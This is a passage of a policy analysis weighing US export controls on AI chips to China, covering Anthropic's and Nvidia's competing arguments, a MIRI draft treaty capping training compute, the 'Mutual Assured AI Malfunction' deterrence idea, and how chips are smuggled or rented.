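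Opponents reply that the controls made China so determined. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip industry programmes years before the controls began. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they could still have sped it up. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided even the H200s that Washington is willing to sell, to develop its own industry. This supports Amodei's claim about China's determination, but suggests that refusing to sell the H200 makes less difference than he implies.

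### What the lead would be for

Amodei and Anthropic fear what the Chinese government would do with the best AI. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and some of those people refuse orders. AI could do the work instead. It could also give China a military advantage over other countries. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

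Anthropic gives a more concrete example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave selected partners the model in April 2026, and says it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used bugs like these to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them.

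Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but finds the military argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models leads to military domination, and why it should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy and alliances. Mythos is a partial answer, because a head start of a few months can be enough in computer security. Amodei offers no comparable evidence for his claim about the swordsmen.

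The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Safety researchers had warned for years against racing, and in February 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked Amodei how he could reconcile that warning with his support for export controls. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed". If the countries are nearly level, each has good reason to keep pushing ahead whatever the danger, while a country with a comfortable lead can slow down, test its models and fix them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

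### How leaky the controls can be

In Amodei's view, export controls can succeed without stopping every chip, as long as they stop the very large orders. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some bought legally, and Amodei valued them all at about $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. At the same price per chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and the most powerful models would need several million.

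The estimate left out rented chips, which Chinese companies could use abroad without smuggling. It may also have underestimated smuggling. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites federal charges alleging that three people diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China in a single scheme.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic and did similar work in Biden's White House, judges the controls by asking where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. He thinks the race would be much tighter. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so supporters can count almost any outcome as a success. Even if Chinese models keep up, supporters can say they would otherwise have been ahead. Complaints from Chinese developers are better evidence. Anthropic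 cites several who say the shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, including an executive who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

### How large a lead, and over whom

The Biden administration called its policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would tightly restrict a few technologies and leave most trade with China alone. BIS has since extended the original chip rule to cover high-bandwidth memory, dozens of countries and rented computing. Critics think the policy's scope keeps growing. Supporters can answer that nearly all of these additions limit China's access to the same thing, large amounts of AI compute, and that BIS has mostly been closing gaps in the existing controls.

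Before 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead in technology, an approach officials called a sliding scale. Sullivan dropped that principle for advanced chips in September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rule, and said the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Amodei used nearly the same words in September 2026, according to NDTV. Anthropic's paper specifies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

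In 2025, Moolenaar proposed something closer to a fixed lead. Under his proposal, American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best it made in quantity, while the government kept China's total AI compute to about a tenth of America's. The Trump administration's terms for the H200 also resemble the old sliding scale, since they let China buy a chip with less than half the total processing performance of Nvidia's B200. People who want the largest possible lead have no reason to accept either arrangement, because any chip that helps China shortens the lead.

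Supporters of denial also disagree about how many countries the rules should cover. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences almost everywhere. The rule of November 2026 picks out five countries that, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. He is also wary of very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, even if no chip reaches China, because the local government could seize them and use the AI.

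Wider controls could work against Anthropic's aim of having the world run on American AI, because a government that has to wait for an American licence may buy elsewhere. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV. China can also retaliate, for example by restricting rare earth exports. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other issue between them.

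### Guarding the models as well as the chips

Stolen weights would give China the result of the compute it was denied, so Amodei wants the law to require companies with advanced models to protect their weights, hire people to attack their defences, and work with the government against the most capable attackers. In its paper, Anthropic also calls for action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

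Denying chips probably makes model theft more attractive, because a lab that can't train a frontier model has more to gain from stealing one. But a chip shortage would limit how much the lab could use a stolen model. Anthropic argues that a shortage would also hamper distillation, because the copying lab needs a minimum amount of compute to train its own model.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

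A lead over China does not improve safety if American developers use it up racing each other, and keeping chips from China does not prevent that. Amodei's answer is a common set of laws for companies in democratic countries. In June 2026 he proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block a dangerous release.

In January Amodei called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", but in September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators inside the company. But President Trump, whose government decides which chips China can buy, rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". In November *We Must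 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

Amodei can fairly reply that a country needs a lead to have the option of caution, though nobody has shown that a lead makes caution likely. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If the lead is 18 months and developers use 12 of them for safety work, only six remain for military advantage. In May 2026, Anthropic described the lead as "at least several months", which leaves little time for either.

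Anthropic also expects China to cooperate more readily on safety when the United States is far ahead, but the early signs are poor. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script. The essay also called on Washington to sell China no powerful chips.

### Are the advocates protecting their own business?

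Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would deprive of chips. NDTV reports that two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, offer models close to the American ones, often at a fraction of the cost, and threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also needs huge numbers of chips, so it gains if Chinese companies can't bid for them. Quartz says Amodei delivered his January 2026 warning "from a podium built out of venture capital", and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals.

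Anthropic can answer the charge of self-interest by pointing to business it has turned away. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that in September 2025 it became the only frontier developer to refuse customers worldwide that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted regions. That costs it sales, though perhaps fewer than cheap Chinese competitors could take. A better reply is that Sullivan was arguing for the largest possible lead when Anthropic was a small start-up, and that Moolenaar and Feith don't sell models. Nvidia also has a stake, since it profits if opponents of the controls win. These interests don't settle whether the controls work, but Anthropic's are a good reason to check its figures against sources with less at stake.

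### The facts the argument needs

The case for denial depends on several claims that evidence could confirm or refute:

- A developer with far less compute cannot keep up for long through better algorithms.
- China's own factories will supply much less AI compute than it needs until very powerful AI arrives.
- Smuggling and renting provide far fewer chips than China would buy if sales were legal.
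- Chinese labs cannot make up the difference by stealing weights or distilling American models.
- A lead of a year or two is worth having, either because armed forces can use it before China catches up or because developers spend part of it on safety.
- China's retaliation would cost the United States and its allies less than the lead is worth.

The first four must all be true, because if any one is false, China has another way to get models about as good as America's. The fifth is easier to satisfy, since either use of the lead would be enough.

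## The case for selling chips and spreading American technology

Critics of a chip ban think the United States gains more when other countries build their AI on American technology than when it withholds that technology. Some would include China among those countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has argued for years that the company should be free to compete there, and Trump administration officials made a similar case when they allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200 chips.

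At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

- Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software find it costly to leave, so they stay dependent on an American supplier.
- If American companies can't sell in China, Huawei has a protected home market, where it can earn the money and experience to make better chips and export them.
- Foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead.
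- The country whose technology the world runs on sets the standards, and has more say over who gets the best equipment.

Someone who accepts all four can admit that American chips help Chinese developers and still think a ban does the United States more harm than good. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that "access to advanced technology carries risks, and national security must set the boundaries," according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*.

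### What supporters have said

On an earnings call in 2025, Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that American companies were effectively shut out. He said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competitors "only strengthens them abroad", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In his December statement he compared AI to 5G mobile networks. Huawei became the largest supplier of network equipment, no big American company made a rival product, and the American government spent years pressing its allies to keep Huawei out. In *I take full responsibility*, Huang argued that American standards would strengthen the government's "ability to shape who can access the most advanced technology".

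The 5G comparison supports his case for offering other countries an American alternative better than his case for supplying China. Huawei was buying billions of dollars' worth of American components while it won those contracts, so American sales to China did not prevent the company's rise and may have helped it.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made the dependence argument most bluntly when he told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". A stack is the set of layers that make up an AI system, from chips through software to models. Chinese officials reportedly took offence and discouraged companies from buying the H20. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued instead that selling weaker Nvidia chips to China would deny Huawei a huge share of the Chinese market, which it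 could otherwise use to expand abroad.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the whole AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. But it also recommended denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries, so it supports sales to Brazil or India more than sales to China.

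### How CUDA makes it costly to leave Nvidia

CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general calculation. Before Nvidia released it in 2007, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. CUDA let them use a version of C, a common programming language. Nvidia has since added libraries of ready-made routines for the multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation and for moving data between chips. Nvidia gives all this software away but supports it only on its own chips.

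Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta first developed, which calls Nvidia's libraries. Moving a standard model to another company's chips may therefore take only small changes. It takes more work when speed matters, because engineers then write kernels, small programs that each control how a chip carries out one operation, and tune them to a particular chip's memory and circuits. A kernel may run slowly on a different chip, or not at all. Engineers then have to rewrite it and check that the results still match, because small numerical differences can ruin a long training run. They also meet more unfamiliar bugs, because fewer people have used the other chip and reported its faults, and each new Nvidia customer widens that gap.

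The cost of switching away from CUDA deters small developers much more than large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that rewriting and testing a company's software costs $25 million, and that a rival's chips do the same work for 20% less. A company that spends $20 million a year on chips would save $4 million a year and need more than six years to recover the cost. One that spends $2 billion a year would save $400 million a year and recover it in under a month. Google already does much of its AI work on chips it designed itself. The Chinese companies that most worry U.S. officials are also large, and they have the most to gain from an alternative.

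Several developments are making it easier to move from CUDA to other systems. Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, lets engineers write one kernel for chips from more than one maker. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, has a tool that converts much CUDA code to its own system. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would publish the source code of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, so that outsiders could improve it. AI models could make the move easier still, since a good coding model can rewrite a kernel and test it against the original.

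A ban can also erode CUDA's advantage. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to spend months making Huawei's work well, but one that can't buy them has to. It does most of that work only once, and the improved software makes Huawei's chips more attractive to the next customer. Huang's supporters have a strong argument here, because some of those developers would not return to Nvidia even if Washington later lifted the ban.

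It is less clear what leverage Washington would gain from foreign dependence on American chips. In an interview quoted by The Korea Times, Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer, who hooks a customer and then has power over him. But a chip keeps working for years after delivery. The United States could withhold the next generation of chips or software updates, but the harm would come slowly, and other customers would see the danger of relying on an American supplier.

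### Which chips, and for which countries

People who favour selling disagree about how far to go, but almost nobody in public life would sell China everything. Nvidia asked for permission to sell China its Blackwell chips, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Unlimited sales would leave Huawei with the fewest customers, but would also give Chinese laboratories and the Chinese army all the compute they could pay for.

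Lutnick preferred to sell China chips a generation or two behind the best, and the administration's conditional approval of the H200 follows that approach. In November 2026 President Trump extended it to Blackwell chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he told Fox News that he would allow them to go to China in "two years or three years" because Nvidia would have something better by then. He described the chips already approved as "semi-obsolete".

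The remark changed no rule, and the B200 is still much too powerful to qualify under the terms for the H200. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could keep the promise only at the early end of his range. China would also wait longer than it did for the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024 and Trump agreed to let China have in December 2025. By late 2028 the first Blackwell chips will be about four years old. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026), Trump said in December that two new chips would outdo Blackwell and that China should not get the technology. This is consistent with the November remark if he meant the new chips.

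Selling older chips would keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's CUDA software only if the chips were more useful to them than Huawei's, but more useful chips would also help them build better models. Both effects depend on how the chips compare with those China can make. Trump compared Blackwell with Nvidia's next product rather than with Chinese chips.

A third policy is to sell freely to other countries but not to China. The American AI exports programme, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, supports this policy. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to supply. The government selects some packages and can back them with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. A ministry that wants an AI system for its hospitals could then buy everything from one American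 group instead of from Huawei. The companies must still obey export controls.

Many supporters of denying chips to China, including Amodei, also want friendly countries to have American chips, but worry that some of them will end up serving China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 reflects that worry. Its licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries makes the exports programme harder to run there. The requirement does not cover data centres owned by American companies, so the United States can still spread its technology in those countries through them, but a government that wants its own data centre has to wait for a licence.

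The administration is divided. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) describes rival camps around Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and says Bessent's camp wants to cut China off from advanced American technology. Bessent complained in November that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

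### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Nvidia would make money from the policy its chief executive, Jensen Huang, recommends. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 3 December 2026, partly about the alleged diversion of chips by Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "putting America's national security at risk" to raise profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denies knowingly diverting chips or breaking export law. He also told the hearing that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

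Huang's defenders can reply that a policy can benefit both a company and its country. Nvidia and the United States both want Huawei to stay weak. But their interests differ when a sale helps the Chinese army, because Nvidia still profits from it. Nvidia's supporters in government aren't fully disinterested either, since Washington takes a 25% share of H200 sales to China.

The financial interest is a good reason to check the premise about research, which is the weakest of the four. Nvidia's revenue is about $385 billion a year at the rate of the quarter it reported in August 2026. Winning the whole $50 billion Chinese market that Huang described would raise that by only about 13%. Advanced packaging is also in short supply, so Nvidia can probably sell to another customer any chip it can't sell to China. Chinese sales would matter more to its research if the AI boom ended.

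The premise about Huawei has support from people who don't profit from Nvidia's sales. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who expect tighter controls to encourage Chinese innovation. Their opinion is weak evidence because Beijing wants the controls removed, but Beijing's behaviour is stronger evidence. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products that Washington had licensed. Beijing probably wouldn't deprive its own AI companies of useful chips unless it expected Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to benefit.

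Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a businesswoman. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, though there is no public proof. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, but The Straits Times reported that his resignation had weakened the company's influence in Congress and helped the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. His conduct doesn't affect how costly it is to leave CUDA or how much Huawei gains from a protected market, so it isn't evidence for or against the argument for selling chips.

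### A country that buys chips and builds its own

China could buy American chips and develop replacements at the same time. Amodei expects it to, and wrote in January 2026, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." The international politics outlet GZERO Media says China is already dependent on them, since people smuggle them in, but it still spends heavily on making its own. This suggests that dependence isn't enough to discourage that spending.

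Supporters of chip sales can answer that the sales only need to slow Huawei down. The Chinese government may be determined to replace Nvidia, but Chinese internet companies mainly want chips that work. When they buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses income and demanding customers whose complaints would help it improve its software. A chip industry that depends on government orders could stay behind for a long time.

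That answer assumes Chinese companies are free to choose, and Beijing's limits on the H200 show that they aren't. Beijing can let in enough foreign chips to meet its most urgent needs and reserve the rest of the demand for Huawei. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Nvidia has since made the supply less dependable by announcing in November 2026 that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, despite having government approval.

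The dependence argument is more convincing for countries that have no plan to make advanced chips. If Egypt builds its data centres with Nvidia chips, it won't develop its own replacement, and Huawei loses a customer. In China, Nvidia's sales hold Huawei back only if Huawei is short of customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, each Nvidia chip that reaches China adds to China's compute and takes almost nothing from Huawei.

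## The case against a race, and for agreed limits on AI computing

Some people object to the chip controls for reasons other than Nvidia's sales. China's government calls the controls unfair. Some researchers think a race for AI makes an accident or a war more likely. Others would keep the controls but have Washington and Beijing run them together, to limit how large a model anyone may train. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others, since the controls could, for example, be unfair and still make the world safer.

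### Sovereignty and fairness

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its remote-access rule, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the United States had "abused export controls" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The same day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for American law that reaches people and goods outside the United States. Six days later a reporter asked whether China was negotiating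 to buy the older chips that President Trump had talked of selling. Guo replied that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

Beijing is right about how far the rule reaches, since it can apply to Taiwanese-made chips bound for a German data centre. The charge of coercion is harder to sustain. The United States can answer that it is deciding who may have goods made with its technology, and that no country has a right to buy them. China also uses export controls. After BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025, China restricted rare earth exports the next month, and both governments then shelved their measures, according to CNA. Beijing also complains of harm to Chinese companies, but it has limited their purchases of H200s that Washington had licensed.

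A data-centre operator in Malaysia can object that it needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned competitor nearby does not. Malaysia's government had no vote on the rule. The United Arab Emirates has won easier terms, but Washington still chooses which Emirati companies qualify. Some allied governments protested in 2025 when the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers.

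BIS can reply that a rule covering only China would be easy to evade through neighbouring countries. BIS can also punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one, which partly explains the exemption. But the affected countries still have no say in the rules. A joint system for checking where chips go might satisfy them better than an exemption that the Secretary of Commerce can withdraw.

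### How denial could make AI more dangerous

Critics of chip export controls argue that they are dangerous because denying China chips convinces Beijing that it is in a race, and a government that fears losing accepts risks it would otherwise refuse. They also argue that the dispute over chips closes the channels through which the two sides might warn each other of an accident, and raises the stakes over Taiwan. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

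There is good evidence, including the exchange of September and October 2025, that export controls provoke countermeasures. The controls have probably intensified the rivalry rather than created it, since China's main chip programmes predate them.

The claim that rivals then neglect safety rests mostly on theory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a simple model in 2016 in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more hostility between the teams raises the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) make a similar point from history in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project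 would accept a chance of no more than three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a chance above 10% of losing control of their systems to avoid falling behind.

Supporters of denial can use the same reasoning, as Amodei does when he argues that a large American lead leaves room for caution. But a large lead also gives China more reason to take risks. To show that denial has made AI less safe, one would need cases in which a Chinese or American developer skipped a test because of the chip rivalry, and a way to rule out ordinary commercial pressure, since American companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry.

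#### The talks of 2026

The US-China dialogue on AI is a partial test of the claim about closed channels. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

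Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the purpose on 10 November. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention limits on computing. Six days later BIS issued the remote-access rule, just before Trump flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the disagreement might affect the first official dialogue on AI safety.

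The two governments agreed to this dialogue after four years of chip controls, so controls don't prevent talks, though they may make talks less productive. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed, but she blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Trump's stance on regulation is another obstacle, and it has little to do with chips. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

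#### Taiwan

The step about Taiwan has the least direct evidence. A war that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off the world's main supply of advanced AI chips. If China could buy those chips freely, it would lose them too. But the controls already deny China the best ones, so more of the loss would fall on the United States and its allies, which gives China less reason to avoid a war. A Chinese leader might even see the destruction of the factories as a way to catch up.

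This argument is plausible, but chips are a small part of what China would risk by attacking Taiwan. Chinese companies still buy large numbers of less advanced chips from the island, and capturing the factories would not give China a working supply, because the factories depend on foreign machines and materials. The controls probably change China's calculation a little. A claim that they make war likely would need evidence about how Chinese leaders weigh the decision to attack.

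### A draft agreement to limit training

Every advanced chip passes through a few companies, which could also help two rivals check that neither is secretly building something dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan, with a full treaty text and commentary. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The team fears that building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it until developers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

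#### What the agreement counts

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Total operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Some models already exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times as many as the draft would allow. People could keep using such models but could not develop them much further.

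The draft would also require any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building open to inspection. (The threshold in BIS's remote-access rule is about 47 times higher.) The 16-H100 threshold follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that needs no permission, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

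Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make cheating easier, such as ways to train one model across many scattered clusters.

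Research is hard to inspect directly, so the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers to enforce its ban on research. Its commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to enforce such a ban but leaves open which research governments should forbid. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a similar proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the computing limit as algorithms improve. That avoids policing research, but the limit might eventually fall to what an ordinary computer can do.

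#### Who inspects, and what happens after a breach

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would keep a register of declared chips. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre before it began. Large data centres could stay privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

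Chips might eventually do some of this checking by reporting their location or what they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to locate computing hardware and check that it isn't performing a large training run. Scher and colleagues expect reliable on-chip checks to take two to five years to develop and would start with human inspectors.

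If one country suspects another, the accused must explain itself within five days. The council can order a surprise inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Other members agree not to retaliate. A country can leave with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters.

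The draft has a serious weakness because its inspections need the consent of every council member, so China or the United States could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as evidence of guilt. That might be enough to detect a huge data centre, which satellites can find, but is less likely to be enough for a few hundred chips in a military base.

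Export controls would continue under the agreement, but they would depend on membership. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. China could therefore get chips by joining and accepting inspection, an option that current American rules do not offer. The plan does much less for Malaysia, which would still be subject to rules that two larger countries wrote.

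Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead, risks exposing commercial secrets and could give governments tools of repression. They argue that a race is worse because a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence. Neither government currently wants such an agreement, which is the largest obstacle. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

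### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* combines a slowdown with continued chip denial, so democracies would give up some of their lead to be cautious. Under the MIRI draft, both sides would stop, so neither would need a lead to be cautious.

The difference matters because the lead may be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A longer slowdown would need China to slow down too, and Amodei's policy gives it little reason to if the chip ban stays in place whatever China does. Amodei can answer that a country with plenty of chips could more easily break a promise to slow down, and that Anthropic expects China to cooperate more readily if it is behind in AI.

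### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that neither rival will trust the other to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. The MIRI draft, which came out eight months later, tries to answer the second objection with inspectors and the threat of force.

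They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that China could not safely wait to see how the project turned out, because success might give the United States complete military dominance and a loss of control would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for superintelligence. Those rivals might spy on the project, corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, at the extreme, fire missiles at its data centre. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War, and claim that it already exists.

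This plan treats chips and weights differently from Amodei's. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips as they track enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small rogue states. They support stopping smuggling to China, but they also want the United States to encourage China to guard its own chips, much as the US government helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

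They want companies to protect weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think protecting them against a superpower is implausible. They argue that it would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American AI companies. It could also make sabotage more likely, since a rival that can't see inside a project may assume the worst.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably only delay advanced AI. If companies made their projects very hard to hack, a rival could stop them only with missiles, which would make a crisis much more dangerous. Governments already have other reasons to strengthen defences against hacking, so this kind of deterrence may weaken over time.

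Hendrycks and colleagues propose to limit the danger with agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from attempts to build superintelligence. They doubt that a country could escape the threat by building data centres underground, because this would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the construction.

Secrecy also weakens the proposal, because deterrence works only if each side knows that the other can and will attack. The cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues favour are hard to notice, since training runs often go wrong by themselves. A developer might mistake sabotage for a software fault and carry on, or mistake a fault for sabotage and persuade its government to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence had less of this problem because nobody could overlook a nuclear attack. Deciding what would justify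 an attack is also harder with AI. The same data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next, and the two governments have not agreed on which models are too dangerous to build.

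## Smuggled chips and rented computing

Every policy described so far, except selling to anyone who can pay, requires governments to keep chips from certain buyers. Chinese companies have got round the American controls by buying chips that brokers smuggled into China, which is a crime under American law, and by renting chips that stay abroad, which Washington mostly allowed until November 2026. Public estimates suggest that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that rented chips could soon supply a similar amount.

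### How smugglers move the chips

A smuggler needs a buyer who can order chips without arousing suspicion. The buyer may be a shell company with no real business, or a cloud company that runs a data centre and diverts only some of the chips it buys. The buyer is often in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, where until November 2026 most buyers needed no American licence. It orders complete servers containing the chips and tells the manufacturer that it will use them itself. Brokers then repack the servers, change the labels and paperwork, and ship them to Hong Kong or mainland China. Some have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Dealers in China can sell the chips fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it,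 as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. They may charge up to twice the manufacturer's price.

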